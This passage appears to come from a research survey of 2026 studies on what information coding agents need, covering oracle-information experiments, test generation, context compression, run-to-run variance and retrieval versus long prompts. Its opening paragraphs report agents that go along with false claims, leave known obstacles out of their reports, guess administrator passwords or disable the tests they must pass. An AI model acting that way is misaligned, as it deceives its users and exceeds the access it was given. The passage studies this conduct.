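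Harnesses can change some closely related behavior. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) includes a test in which a user insists on a claim that the repository's documentation contradicts. Claude Code never silently went along with the false claim in six replies, while Codex did so every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Google's own harness and in all six in OpenCode.

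Agents may also notice problems and leave them out of their closing messages. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked questions about the state of 37 coding tasks. The agents answered 93.6% correctly, readers with the full record of the work answered 92.7%, and readers with only the agents' reports answered 52.0%. Some of the agents that "carried on" may therefore have known that a number was missing without mentioning it at the end, and the researchers would have had to ask them to find out.

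Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, measured more directly whether agents act on what they have found. They added obstacles to 102 repair tasks that could normally be solved, such as unreadable source code, a missing package or a folder that the agent couldn't change. Eight models attempted the tasks with a limit of 80 steps. When an obstacle required outside help, agents gathered enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs, on average by about the eighth step. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued to the step limit. Some agents tried to guess administrator passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass, always after the evidence was clear.

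Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a human and instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%. The agents could already submit unfinished work and mark it as unverified, so the improvement came from a clearer way to ask for help. The effect varied widely by model. Kimi K2.5 reached the limit 73 percentage points less often, while Qwen3-Coder-30B asked for help in only 19.7% of the runs that needed it. The tool also made GPT-5.6 Terra give up too early in nine runs where the fault was temporary and retrying would have worked.

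Newer models are not necessarily better at reporting gaps. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's suggested instructions for GPT-6.2 address part of the problem by telling the model to make reasonable assumptions that are easy to reverse, state them, and stop and ask when it is blocked. A reviewer can catch an invented value much more easily when the agent labels it as an assumption than when it appears unmarked in a finished patch.

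### When the facts are present but harder to trace

Deleting a fact is an extreme test. In everyday work, the information is more often somewhere in the repository but hard to find or connect. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMirage*, studied this by rearranging the repositories in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the programs do. They made three kinds of change around the file that needed repair:

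- They replaced direct imports of outside modules with chains of four intermediate files, so the agent had to follow the chain to see what the code was importing.
- They renamed the file, put a folder with its old name in its place to pass requests on to it, and added similar-looking decoy files nearby.
- They moved constants out of the code and into separate data files.

The original tests still passed after these changes, and the known correct solutions still worked. The agents had the same issues to resolve, the same simple harness and the same hidden tests. Even so, the average resolve rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. These are some of the individual results:

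| Model | Original resolve rate (%) | Rearranged (%) | Files read, original | Files read, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2 | 63.2 | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 49.0 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6 | 54.4 | 17.3 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.2 | 42.6 | 4.7 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4 | 18.2 | 1.7 | 7.1 |

Across all eight models, the average number of files read rose from 4.8 to 13.2, but the extra reading didn't make up for the missing clues. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 spent more of their steps exploring before their first edit, and after each search they were more likely to search again than to start editing.

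Every fact was still available, so the 17-point fall measures how much the agents had relied on clear file names, direct imports and nearby constants, rather than the effect of withholding or supplying facts. If the models saw the original projects in training, renaming the files also made that memory less useful, much as renaming Pydantic's functions did, and this may account for some of the fall. The decoys added further difficulty, since ordinary projects rarely contain near-copies of a file with deliberate errors. Messy projects have duplicated code and long import chains, but probably not four intermediate files for a standard module, so the fall is likely larger than it would be in ordinary code.

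Li and colleagues then turned the rearranged repositories into new tasks. They erased a link in an import chain, hid the reference to the real file, or removed the labels from constants, and asked the agent to restore what was missing. They also kept the original issues whose solutions span several files. The average success rate over all four groups of tasks was 25.3%. The paper compares this with the original 66.8%, but most of the tasks are different, so the gap of more than 40 points doesn't measure the effect of the rearrangement. On the issues that span several files, which do allow a fair comparison, average success fell from 34.8% to 17.9%.

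Agents did much better when given a short explanation of the layout, which described the kinds of changes in the repository, such as decoy files and import chains, without identifying the files the agent needed or revealing the answer. With it, GPT-5's success rate rose from 11.1% to 81.9% at restoring import chains and from 36.8% to 61.8% at restoring labels. DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate at identifying the real file rose from 59.9% to 84.5%. Some of this improvement comes from explaining an artificial puzzle, because the explanation included the prefixes Li and colleagues used to name the intermediate files and the data files.

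A second method used no outside information. One agent explored the repository without making repairs and wrote a summary of how the relevant files fit together. Another agent read the summary and did the task. Success rose on all four groups of tasks for each of the four models Li and colleagues tested. Some of the gain may have come from the extra work of using two runs instead of one. But everything in the summary came from the repository, so a single agent could have found the same information and had often failed to put it together.

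## Supplying perfect information about real software issues

Supply experiments give an agent information from the developers' fix or from the hidden tests that grade the patch, without changing the real repository it works on. Researchers call this oracle information because no agent working on an open issue could have it. The improvement in the agent's performance is a rough upper limit on how much a better search tool or test writer could help.

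In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li and colleagues gave coding agents five kinds of perfect information about real software issues. They chose these after reviewing 20 earlier systems and studies, most of which try to improve at least one of the five.

### What the agents received

| Information | Contents |
|---|---|
| Reproduction test | Code of the hidden tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, and a command to run them |
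| Regression test | Names of the tests that already pass and must still pass, and a command to run them |
| Edit location | The files, functions and line ranges that the developers' fix changes |
| Execution context | The chain of function calls that leads to the fault, with the code around each call |
| API usage | Each function call that the fix adds or changes, with its arguments, rough position and definition |

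To get the execution context, Li and colleagues ran the reproduction tests on the broken code and kept the stack trace, the list of nested function calls that a program prints when it crashes. They masked the parts that came from the tests. But many bugs produce a wrong answer instead of a crash, so the trace ends inside the test and doesn't include the faulty code. In those cases, they added recording code where the fix belonged and saved the deepest chain of calls that reached it.

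The five kinds overlap, and some contain parts of the answer. A recorder placed at the edit location reveals that location. The API information for one issue in Sphinx, a documentation generator, includes the call `result.append(addnodes.desc_sig_punctuation('', ', '))` and places it near line 112 of a specific file. Together, the call and its location are nearly a finished line of the fix. The prompt required the agent to use every listed call with exactly the arguments shown. An agent with this information therefore knows much more than one that has only read the function's definition.

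The experiment covered 1,243 issues: 459 from SWE-bench Verified, 353 from SWE-bench-Live, and 431 from the Python and Go parts of SWE-Bench Pro. Li and colleagues had already removed issues whose official fix failed the tests, so the impossible tasks that OpenAI found in these benchmarks should affect these results less. The agents used the harness from *SWE-agent* (2024), which provides a shell and a file editor, and could take up to 120 steps. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older GPT-4o.

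### Gains from each kind of information

The table shows the resolve rate, in percent, for each type of task. About two-thirds of the issues are bug fixes and a quarter are new features. The rest are refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does.

| Information supplied | Bug fixes | New features | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 13.3 | 28.4 |
| Regression test | 29.2 | 15.6 | 29.9 |
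| Edit location | 37.1 | 21.6 | 39.0 |
| API usage | 37.7 | 21.2 | 50.0 |
| Execution context | 39.8 | 22.6 | 40.9 |
| Reproduction test | 67.3 | 59.5 | 70.4 |

For bug fixes, the reproduction test adds 44 points, and nothing else adds more than 17. The gap is even larger for new features, probably because a feature request leaves more details unspecified.

The 23.2% baseline is low. GPT-5 alone resolves over 70% of SWE-bench Verified, so the pooled figures probably reflect mainly the harder benchmarks and GPT-4o. An agent that already succeeds most of the time has fewer percentage points left to gain.

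Excluding functions built into the programming language, about 82% of the calls in the fixes went to functions in the same repository and 18% to outside libraries. An agent therefore needs to find the project's own functions far more often than it needs outside documentation. However, Li and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain from API information came from each group. API information helped less on SWE-bench Verified, which they attribute to the models already knowing the benchmark's built-in functions and popular libraries such as Django and SymPy.

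With all five kinds of information, agents resolved at least 97% of the issues in each of four combinations of model and benchmark. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the five kinds are complete, but the high score is unsurprising, since the agents knew where to edit, which functions to call with which arguments, and how to check the result. The score is still good evidence that nearly all the remaining tasks are solvable.

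Giving an agent two signals together helps show whether one can replace the other. On the Python part of SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 resolved 31.7% of issues with execution context alone and 34.1% when it also had the edit locations, so the two signals must contain much the same information. With execution context and the reproduction test, it resolved 79.1%. The test specifies what the code must do, and the context helps the agent find where to make the change.

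Li and colleagues also conclude that real error traces are more useful than the substitutes from their recorder, but they compared the two on different issues. On SWE-bench-Live, GPT-5 resolved 64.0% of the 72 issues with a real trace and 39.9% of the 281 with a substitute. The issues with real traces were bugs that crash inside the project's code, and the others were not. A crash with a clear error message may be easier to repair with or without the trace, and the paper gives no separate baseline for the two groups. On SWE-bench Verified, the same comparison gives a difference of only 3 to 4 points.

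### Why the reproduction test helps so much

An agent given the reproduction test can see part of what it will be graded on, so it could cheat by writing code that passes the test without fixing the problem. Li and colleagues inspected 50 patches by hand, had GPT-5 label the others, and found no cheating.

The tests might also contain arbitrary details that nobody could guess from the issue, like the function name `get_annotation` in the pylint task. To check this, the researchers replaced the test code with a language model's plain-language description of the required behavior, which left out source code and test assertions. The gain fell by only 4 points, so the agents mostly needed to know what the patch had to do rather than see the test's code.

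This check doesn't show that the agents could have worked out those requirements themselves, because the description came from the hidden tests and may include requirements that the issue never mentions. GPT-5's score on SWE-Bench Pro also fell sharply when Deng and colleagues removed the written requirements from its prompts. Part of the 44-point gain therefore comes from how vague the issues are, and an agent working from a careful specification would probably gain less.

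*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) found a similar dependence on tests. Its harness runs the tests after each patch and assigns a separate sub-agent with a debugger to each failing test. With GPT-5 writing the patches, the harness resolved 94.3% of SWE-bench Verified using the official tests and 68.0% using tests written by another model. On issues where every generated test was valid, it resolved 93.3%. This suggests that invalid tests cause most of the shortfall, although issues that are easy to test may also be easy to fix.

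How much an agent gains from tests depends heavily on its harness. Han and colleagues gave the official tests to five systems running GPT-4.1 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-issue subset. TDFlow resolved 88.8% of the issues, while the other four resolved between 47.8% and 61.0%. SWE-agent, which Li and colleagues used, resolved 49.0%, so their 44-point gain may understate how much the same tests could help in a harness designed to use them.

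### Tests written by agents

In practice, official tests don't exist when an agent starts on a new issue, so somebody has to write them. Agents often write temporary tests without being asked. According to *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), these tests let agents inspect what a program does by running it and printing values. This is different from checking whether the program does what the issue asks for.

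Li and colleagues tested whether information from a stronger agent would help as oracle information does. On 100 issues from each of four benchmark sets, a stronger model spent up to 50 steps extracting one kind of information, and a weaker model then had 70 steps to resolve the issue. Reproduction tests added 19 to 28 points to the weaker model's score, execution context 9 to 14, API usage 8 to 14, edit locations 6 to 12, and regression tests 2 to 4. This ranking is roughly the same as with oracle information.

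When the weaker model did both stages, its score rose by at most 4 points. Most of the gain therefore came from the stronger model, which has to work out part of the solution to write a good test. The weaker model with the stronger model's reproduction tests still did better than the stronger model alone.

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared generated and official tests more directly. One agent writes a test from the issue and the original code. The harness keeps the test only if it fails on that code, as a test for an unfixed bug should. A second agent writes a patch, receives the test's output, and can revise the patch up to five times, but can't change the test. If there is no usable test, the first patch is final. The full official test suite then grades the final patch. The table gives resolve rates in percent, averaged over three repair runs.

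| Repair model and benchmark | No test feedback | Qwen's tests | GPT-5.6's tests | Official tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, Verified | 61.2 | 57.3 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Verified | 81.5 | – | 85.7 | 89.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Pro | 61.6 | – | 62.3 | 73.4 |

Qwen did worse with its own tests than with none. Only 22.2% of its tests were valid, meaning that they failed on the original code and passed on the official fix, compared with 87.8% of GPT-5.6's. A wrong test can lead an agent to change a correct patch, and a test that misses the problem can end the revision too early, because the harness submits the patch as soon as the test passes. After Tao and colleagues trained Qwen to write tests, 62.2% of its tests were valid, and the repair agent's score rose to 64.1% even though that agent was not trained.

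One case from Sphinx shows how a good test helps. The program was splitting the parameter type `dict(str, str)` at the comma, and the agent's first patch changed the wrong parser. The test output contained the garbled text `str) name (dict(str,)`, and the agent then found the parser that was producing it. The agent, a trained version of Qwen, needed two revisions and 75 turns.

The tests GPT-5.6 wrote added almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro, while the official tests added 11.8 points. Tao and colleagues suggest that the generated tests covered too little. Each generated set concentrated on a single behavior. A typical Pro task has three official tests that fail before the fix and must pass after it, compared with one for a typical Verified task, and the Pro average is over 14.

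Official tests raised GPT-5.6's score on SWE-bench Verified by 8.2 points, far less than the 44-point gain for bug fixes in *ORACLE-SWE*. But GPT-5.6 had only 18.5 points left to gain, so the tests eliminated about 44% of its failures, compared with 57% of the bug-fix failures in *ORACLE-SWE*. The agents in *ORACLE-SWE* could also read the tests before writing any code, while *EXECCRITIC* gives feedback only after a first patch and, at least for generated tests, hides the test code.

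### Keeping or cutting the code around an edit

Suppose an agent already knows which lines to change. How much of the surrounding code does it still need? Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, took all 71 issues in SWE-bench Verified whose official fix changes more than one file, and dropped one because its official fix failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the issue and the files that needed changes, in one of three forms:

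| Code in the prompt | Issues resolved | Resolve rate (%) | Average tokens of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 19 of 70 | 27.1 | 25,426 |
| Edited parts in full, outlines of the rest | 23 of 70 | 32.9 | 8,629 |
| Edited parts in full, the rest deleted | 25 of 70 | 35.7 | 6,876 |

The outlines listed the classes and functions in the rest of each file but left out their code. Before collecting any data, Sam-Bodden registered a prediction that outlines would do better than deletion, but they did slightly worse.

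Because the model attempted the same 70 issues each time, the useful evidence comes from issues that it resolved under one condition and not the other. There were four that it resolved only with outlines and six that it resolved only with the surroundings deleted. If the two conditions were equally good, each of these ten issues would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as four to six is

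p = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45 + 120 + 210) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

The numbers in parentheses count the ways to get zero, one, two, three or four heads in ten tosses, and the factor of 2 covers splits in the other direction. This calculation is the exact McNemar test. A p-value of 0.75 means the difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't prove outlines are useless. A rough calculation from the same counts shows that the data are consistent with any effect from a 12-point drop in the resolve rate to a 6-point rise.

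The comparison with whole files is harder to interpret, because the shorter versions reveal where to edit. They show the relevant functions in full and cut nearly everything else, whereas with whole files the model had to find the right place itself. The model resolved seven issues only with the surrounding code deleted and one only with whole files (p = 0.07), but some of that apparent benefit comes from the hint, as Sam-Bodden acknowledges. Outlines and deletion give the same hint, so the comparison between them is fair.

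The model also had only one attempt. It could correct an edit that didn't match the file, but it couldn't run code or open anything else. Outlines are most useful for deciding what to read next, so a working agent, which can keep reading, might gain more from them. It could also recover more easily from deleted code by opening the file.

Sam-Bodden separately tested whether a description could replace the code, using 45 questions about the behavior of 15 classes from three Python projects. The questions came from the projects' own tests. Claude answered 27 correctly from the source code, 6 from function signatures and documentation, and only 4 from a summary. It did equally badly with summaries written by Claude and by a very small model. The summaries averaged under 200 tokens, compared with about 1,100 for the source, so longer ones might do better. The test also measured answers to questions,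 not successful edits. Still, a company that gave an agent brief descriptions instead of its code would be withholding most of the details of how the code behaves.

### Differences between identical runs

Sam-Bodden later repeated the condition with deleted surroundings, using the same model and prompts. The model resolved 23 issues instead of 25, a difference as large as the earlier one between outlines and deletion. Six of the 70 outcomes (about 9%) changed, with four successes becoming failures and two failures becoming successes.

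These runs used temperature 0, which makes a model pick the most likely next token every time. Identical prompts can still produce different answers, because the hardware does many calculations in parallel and small rounding differences can change which token is most likely.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between repeats of the same setup, using 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. They tested 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature, ten times each. Scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of the ten repeats, and temperature 0 didn't remove the variation.

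In one pair of runs, an agent had to add a method to Django's `Paginator` class. Its reasoning was identical in both runs for 93 tokens, until one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later put the new method in the wrong place. The second searched a whole folder, looked at more of the code and resolved the issue. An agent's early choices determine what it reads, so a trivial difference in wording can leave it with different information.

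Similar overall scores can hide differences in which issues an agent resolves from run to run. *SWE-agent* includes six runs with the same setup on SWE-bench Lite. Each run resolved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the issues, but the agent resolved 32.7% of them in at least one run.

With the typical variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found, a researcher testing on all 500 issues needs about 36 runs of each agent to reliably detect a difference of 1 point, nine runs for 2 points, and two for 5 points. With 100 issues, as in the experiment with stronger and weaker models, the random variation would be roughly twice as large. The 44-point gain from reproduction tests is still far too large to be noise, but the 0.6-point difference between edit locations (37.1%) and API usage (37.7%) is too small to distinguish from it.

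### The smallest context that is enough

In *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution*, Jia, Barr and Mechtaev (2026) deleted code from the context given to a model until the repair failed. They call a set of code segments sufficient if a model given the issue, the fault's location and those segments can write a patch that passes the tests. The set is minimal if removing any one segment makes it insufficient. A segment is usually a single function but can be a smaller block of code.

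The researchers began with 10,000 issues and the code that an automatic search had retrieved for each. Their program used the official fix to choose promising combinations of code segments, and tried them until the model could fix the issue. It then tried removing files, functions and smaller blocks, and kept each deletion only if at least half of the model's patches still passed.

The program found a sufficient context for 3,157 issues, with about 50 retrieved segments each. On average, only about four of those segments (8.4%) were necessary. Definitions of data structures and types were the most likely to be necessary (39.2%), and general utility functions were the least likely (7.2%).

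The segments outside the 8.4% may also have contained useful information. If two functions reveal the same fact, the program can delete one and then find that the other is essential. The result also depends on the model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and leaves out the roughly two-thirds of issues for which the program found no sufficient context. Those issues may well need more code, including code that the search never retrieved.

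Jia and colleagues used these results to train SWEzze, a small model that selects which segments to keep. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified in a pipeline where the repair model can't look anything up. The table shows how many of the 500 issues each model resolved.

| Supporting code in the prompt | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 231 | 193 |
| All retrieved code | 266 | 239 | 200 |
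| Code selected by SWEzze | 289 | 261 | 210 |

In the first row, the models had only the issue and the suspected location of the fault. Adding all the retrieved code raised each model's score by less than 2 percentage points, which is within run-to-run noise. Adding only selected parts of that code raised scores by 3.4 to 6.0 points over no supporting code, so some of it was useful once the rest was removed.

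Some issues also depend on a single line of code, which the averages don't show. One bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for charts, involved the wrong screen resolution on a Mac. The compression method SWEzze kept a line from another part of the code that shows how the program scales a figure, `scale = self.figure.dpi / self.device_pixel_ratio`, and the model wrote a correct patch. Two other compression methods dropped that line, and the model failed with both. In a Django issue, by contrast, the model succeeded with no supporting code but failed when a compression method kept one misleading function. The model copied an irrelevant condition from that function into its patch.

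### What a small gain means for restricting access

Every agent in *ORACLE-SWE* still had the whole repository, so a small gain from supplying a piece of information doesn't show that agents can do without it. Agents opened an average of eight files per issue with no extra information, and still opened four when they were told exactly where to edit.

Agents already find much of this information on their own. When Li and colleagues asked agents to identify where an edit belonged, the agents named 74.9% of the correct files and 48.2% of the correct lines. They named only 41.9% of the functions that the official fix used, but when they had the right function, they found its definition 96.5% of the time. As in the billing example, giving an agent the definition mostly saves it a search, so the small gain is weak evidence of how much worse the agent would do without access to the file.

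The experiments by Sam-Bodden and by Jia and colleagues did withhold surrounding code, with little or no loss in performance. In both, however, someone or something with access to the full repository had already chosen where to edit. Sam-Bodden took the location from the official fix. A company that locks part of its repository hides both the code around the edit and the code an agent uses to find where to edit. The agent's score could easily drop by far more than the 0.8 to 1.6 points that separate the first two rows of the SWEzze table.

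## Putting the whole repository in the prompt versus searching it

On a new issue, nobody has marked the place to edit, so the relevant code has to reach the model some other way. There are three common routes:

- Retrieval before the model starts, as in the completion experiments. A program matches code to the issue either by shared words, as BM25 does, or by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
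- A long prompt. The prompt contains the whole codebase, or as much of it as fits, and the model has to find the relevant parts itself.
- Search by an agent. The model starts with little more than the issue and decides after each result where to look next.

There is strong evidence that a model needs access to the whole repository, but little evidence that it needs the whole repository in the prompt at once. The search method matters a lot when the model can search only once, and much less when it can search again.

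### Keyword ranking on the first SWE-bench

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues had to use retrieval because most of the repositories were too long for any model's context window. They ranked files with BM25 and added as many to the prompt as would fit.

| Limit on code in the prompt (tokens) | Files to edit that were in the prompt (%) | Issues resolved by Claude 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 29.6 | 1.96 |
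| 27,000 | 44.4 | 1.87 |
| 50,000 | 51.1 | 1.22 |

Longer prompts contained more of the files that the real fix edited, but Claude 2 resolved fewer issues. Even at 27,000 tokens, almost half of the prompts contained none of those files. Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of issues when given exactly those files, and 5.9% when Jimenez and colleagues cut them down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side, perhaps partly because the cut showed where to edit.

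These numbers are tiny and come from a model that is long out of date, but they show a trade-off that later studies kept finding. A longer prompt is more likely to include the necessary code, but it also includes more code that the model has to ignore.

### Prompts of up to a million tokens

After context windows reached a million tokens, *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could repair bugs in prompts that long. It used 600 issues, 100 for each of six prompt lengths. Each prompt contained the files that the real fix edited, plus random files from the same repository to reach the target length. The model wrote one patch per issue, which was graded with unit tests. The table gives the percentage of issues resolved.

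| Model | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 6 | 5 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each prompt length has its own set of issues, so the issues at longer lengths may be harder. But Gemini resolved 24 of the 100 issues at 256K, about as many as at 32K, so the 256K issues were probably not much harder, and Claude's fall to 3% is probably mostly due to length. There is no similar check on Gemini's own fall at 512K and 1M.

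The benchmark also has multiple-choice questions about how a repository works, with the entire repository in the prompt. Longer prompts lowered scores much less on these questions. Between 32K and 1M tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 75.2% to 69.8%, while GPT-4.1 rose from 72.6% to 80.0%. Guessing would score 25%, and Rando and colleagues had removed the questions that GPT-4 could answer without the repository. So these models could still find and use facts in very long prompts, even though writing a working patch became harder. This fits the earlier result that distance made no difference when a model had to copy a number.

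Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, compared a long prompt with an agent on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The small model GPT-5-nano resolved 31% as an agent with only a shell, but none when given a single 64,000-token prompt that contained every file to be edited. Qwen3-Coder-30B resolved 7% from the same kind of prompt.

Raju and colleagues also found that the agents' runs averaged under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, including everything the agent read and wrote. That is less than half the length of the single prompt and under 1% of an average SWE-bench repository. Longer runs failed more often, but the researchers say they can't tell whether the extra text confused the models or harder issues took longer.

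The gap between 31% and 0% is a poor measure of how much the prompt's length hurt performance, though. The agent could run code, read the errors and try again, while the single prompt allowed only one attempt. Raju and colleagues also didn't test a short single prompt, so GPT-5-nano might have done badly at any length. Many of its patches failed because they had the wrong line numbers or edited files that didn't exist.

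### The format of the patch

A standard patch gives the line numbers of each change and must reproduce the surrounding lines exactly. Language models are bad at this. When Sam-Bodden asked for such patches while developing his experiment, 7 of 9 failed to apply. He switched to a format in which the model quotes the old text and writes its replacement, and an ordinary program builds the patch from these.

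With that search-and-replace format, long prompts look far better. Hrubec and Cito (2026), in *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification*, rebuilt an earlier system called DirectSolve, which gives the model no tools. It works in three steps:

1. The model sees the repository's file paths, without any code, and ranks the files by how relevant they seem to the issue.
2. A program adds the files to a prompt in that order, up to 100,000 tokens.
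3. The model writes a patch. If the output is malformed, it can try again up to five times.

GPT-5-mini resolved 50.0% of SWE-bench Verified this way, with an average prompt of about 90,500 tokens. The original DirectSolve resolved 50.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 resolved 46% of a sample of 100 issues with prompts of about 87,000 tokens, but only 1% in LongCodeBench at both 64K and 128K tokens. The issues were different, and LongCodeBench filled its prompts with random files instead of files the model had picked. Even so, the 45-point gap at similar prompt lengths suggests that LongCodeBench's low scores are due in large part to how the model had to write its answer.

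A model can work well with 90,000 tokens of code in its prompt, but this is only about 2% of an average SWE-bench repository, and the system had left out all tests and documentation. DirectSolve is therefore a form of retrieval with a large token limit. The large limit was useful because prompts of 100,000 tokens contained about 91% of the files that needed changes, compared with less than 70% at 20,000. A model that can pick files from their paths alone may also be relying on what it learned about these well-known projects in training, which would make file selection look easier than it is for private code.

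Hrubec and Cito then repeated this approach with shortened code, removing comments, documentation, import statements and unnecessary spaces, and giving variables, functions and classes shorter names. This cut the average prompt by 42%, to about 52,800 tokens, but the resolve rate fell from 50.0% to 38.0%. Most of the deleted text makes no difference when the program runs, but it evidently helped the model.

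They also tested the changes one at a time with GPT-4.1 on 100 issues. Removing the documentation inside the code saved 22% of the tokens and lowered the score from 46% to 43%. Shortening variable names saved only 3% of the tokens, but the score fell to 38%, or 43% when the prompt included a table of the original names. With so few issues, differences of this size could be due to chance, but they fit with *RepoMirage*, where agents did worse once file names and imports no longer showed what the code was for.

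### Choosing a few files

The newest of these comparisons, *Skip the Compressor* (Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), tests models from 2026 on issues they are less likely to have memorized. It uses 300 issues from 300 repositories, all created between January 2025 and May 2026. For each issue, the model received one prompt and wrote one patch. All the methods of selecting code had about the same token budget, which averaged around 14,000 tokens per issue for GPT-5.6 and 27,000 for Claude Opus 5.

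| Code in the prompt | Files to edit that were in the prompt, GPT-5.6 (%) | Resolved by GPT-5.6 (%) | Resolved by Claude Opus 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Pieces of code ranked by embeddings | 57.9 | 22.7 | 33.7 |
| Pieces of code ranked by keywords | 58.3 | 29.0 | 34.0 |
| Whole files ranked by keywords | 49.8 | 34.3 | 34.0 |
| Whole functions ranked by a specially trained retriever | 71.7 | 43.0 | 45.0 |
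| Files chosen by the model, with short extracts from others | 79.0 | 43.7 | 46.7 |
| Files that the real fix edited | 97.0 | 49.3 | 46.3 |

The first row is the best evidence that access matters. Both models failed on nearly all the issues without any code, and resolved about 34 or 35 percentage points more with the files they had chosen themselves. As with code completion, this difference is both the effect of supplying code and the effect of withholding it.

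The model chooses files from a list of file paths. It gives two independent answers about which files must change, and a program keeps the files that appear in both. The model can then request up to four text searches, such as a search for a function's callers, and the program adds short extracts from the results. This method is partway between retrieval and an agent, because the model chooses what to search for but can't revise its choices after reading the results.

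Letting the model choose the files did nearly as well as perfect knowledge of which files to edit, which added 5.7 points for GPT-5.6 and nothing for Claude. The simple retrievers did much worse because they often failed to find the code behind the issue. For GPT-5.6, between 26% and 29% of their prompts contained no file that needed editing, compared with 3.4% when the model chose. In one case, the bug report was a shell script that ran `dvc add` and `dvc diff`, commands from a data management tool. The bug was in `dvc/repo/diff.py`, but both methods that ranked pieces of code filled the prompt with test files such as `test_diff.py`, which look more like the report than the faulty file does.

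Shortening the code caused a different problem. One issue in the study was that some error messages in Twine, a tool for publishing Python packages, lacked the `f` that makes Python insert values into a string. The compression program LLMLingua-2 kept the right file but deleted `f`s and quotation marks from it, so the model tried to replace a line that didn't exist. Across all 300 issues, GPT-5.6 resolved 30.0% with LLMLingua-2's shortened code, even though the prompt contained the right files about as often as when the model chose the files itself.

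Even Claude's prompts in this study were short compared with a million-token window. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. As inputs got longer, models still got worse at tracking a changing state and at learning a pattern from examples. These tasks don't involve code, so the results are weak evidence of how many bugs a current model could fix from a very long prompt. *RepoReasoner* (2026) uses code, but it compares only 10,000 and 30,000 tokens of retrieved context, and the task is to predict a program's output. With 30,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-235B did slightly better, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fell from 40.4% to 37.8%.

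None of these studies found a benefit from putting the whole repository in the prompt, and filling a million-token window for every issue would be expensive. The results don't rule out a benefit, though, especially for a small repository that fits comfortably in the window.

### Keyword search, embeddings and plain text search

If the model can search for itself, the search tool it uses may matter. Developers usually give agents a shell with grep, a standard program that finds lines containing a given text. A company can also build an index of embeddings, which lets the agent find code by meaning.

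*Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how BM25 keyword search and embedding search can each fail, using two descriptions of the same change to the Python library pandas. In the original title, the developer complained that the `names` parameter of `DataFrame.reset_index` "can't be a tuple as docs state". The words "DOC" and "docs" led BM25 to rank a documentation file first and the right file eighth, while embedding search ranked the right file first. When a language model rewrote the description in wording closer to the code, BM25 ranked the right file first and embedding search ranked it seventh.

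Embeddings usually beat BM25 on code search benchmarks. Xue and colleagues found that much of this lead came from how researchers ran the tests, for example by cutting files into small pieces, which suits embeddings but not BM25. On issues from SWE-bench Verified, the embedding search scored 0.532 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards putting the right files near the top. BM25 scored 0.498 when it ranked whole files, and 0.613 after a language model had read each issue and added function names and other terms it expected to find in the code. An agent with grep can do something similar by choosing its own search terms, and it can try again if a search finds nothing.

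Xue and colleagues then tested search tools inside an agent. They ran each tool with the same 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 96 tasks, with a limit of 30 steps. The agent edited exactly the right set of files in 13 tasks with an ordinary shell, 14 with embeddings, 16 with BM25, and 17 with a program that chose between embeddings and BM25 for each task. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. When they varied the model instead, on 30 of the tasks, the number of tasks in which the agent edited exactly the right files ranged from 1 with Gemma 4 31B to 9 with Kimi K3.

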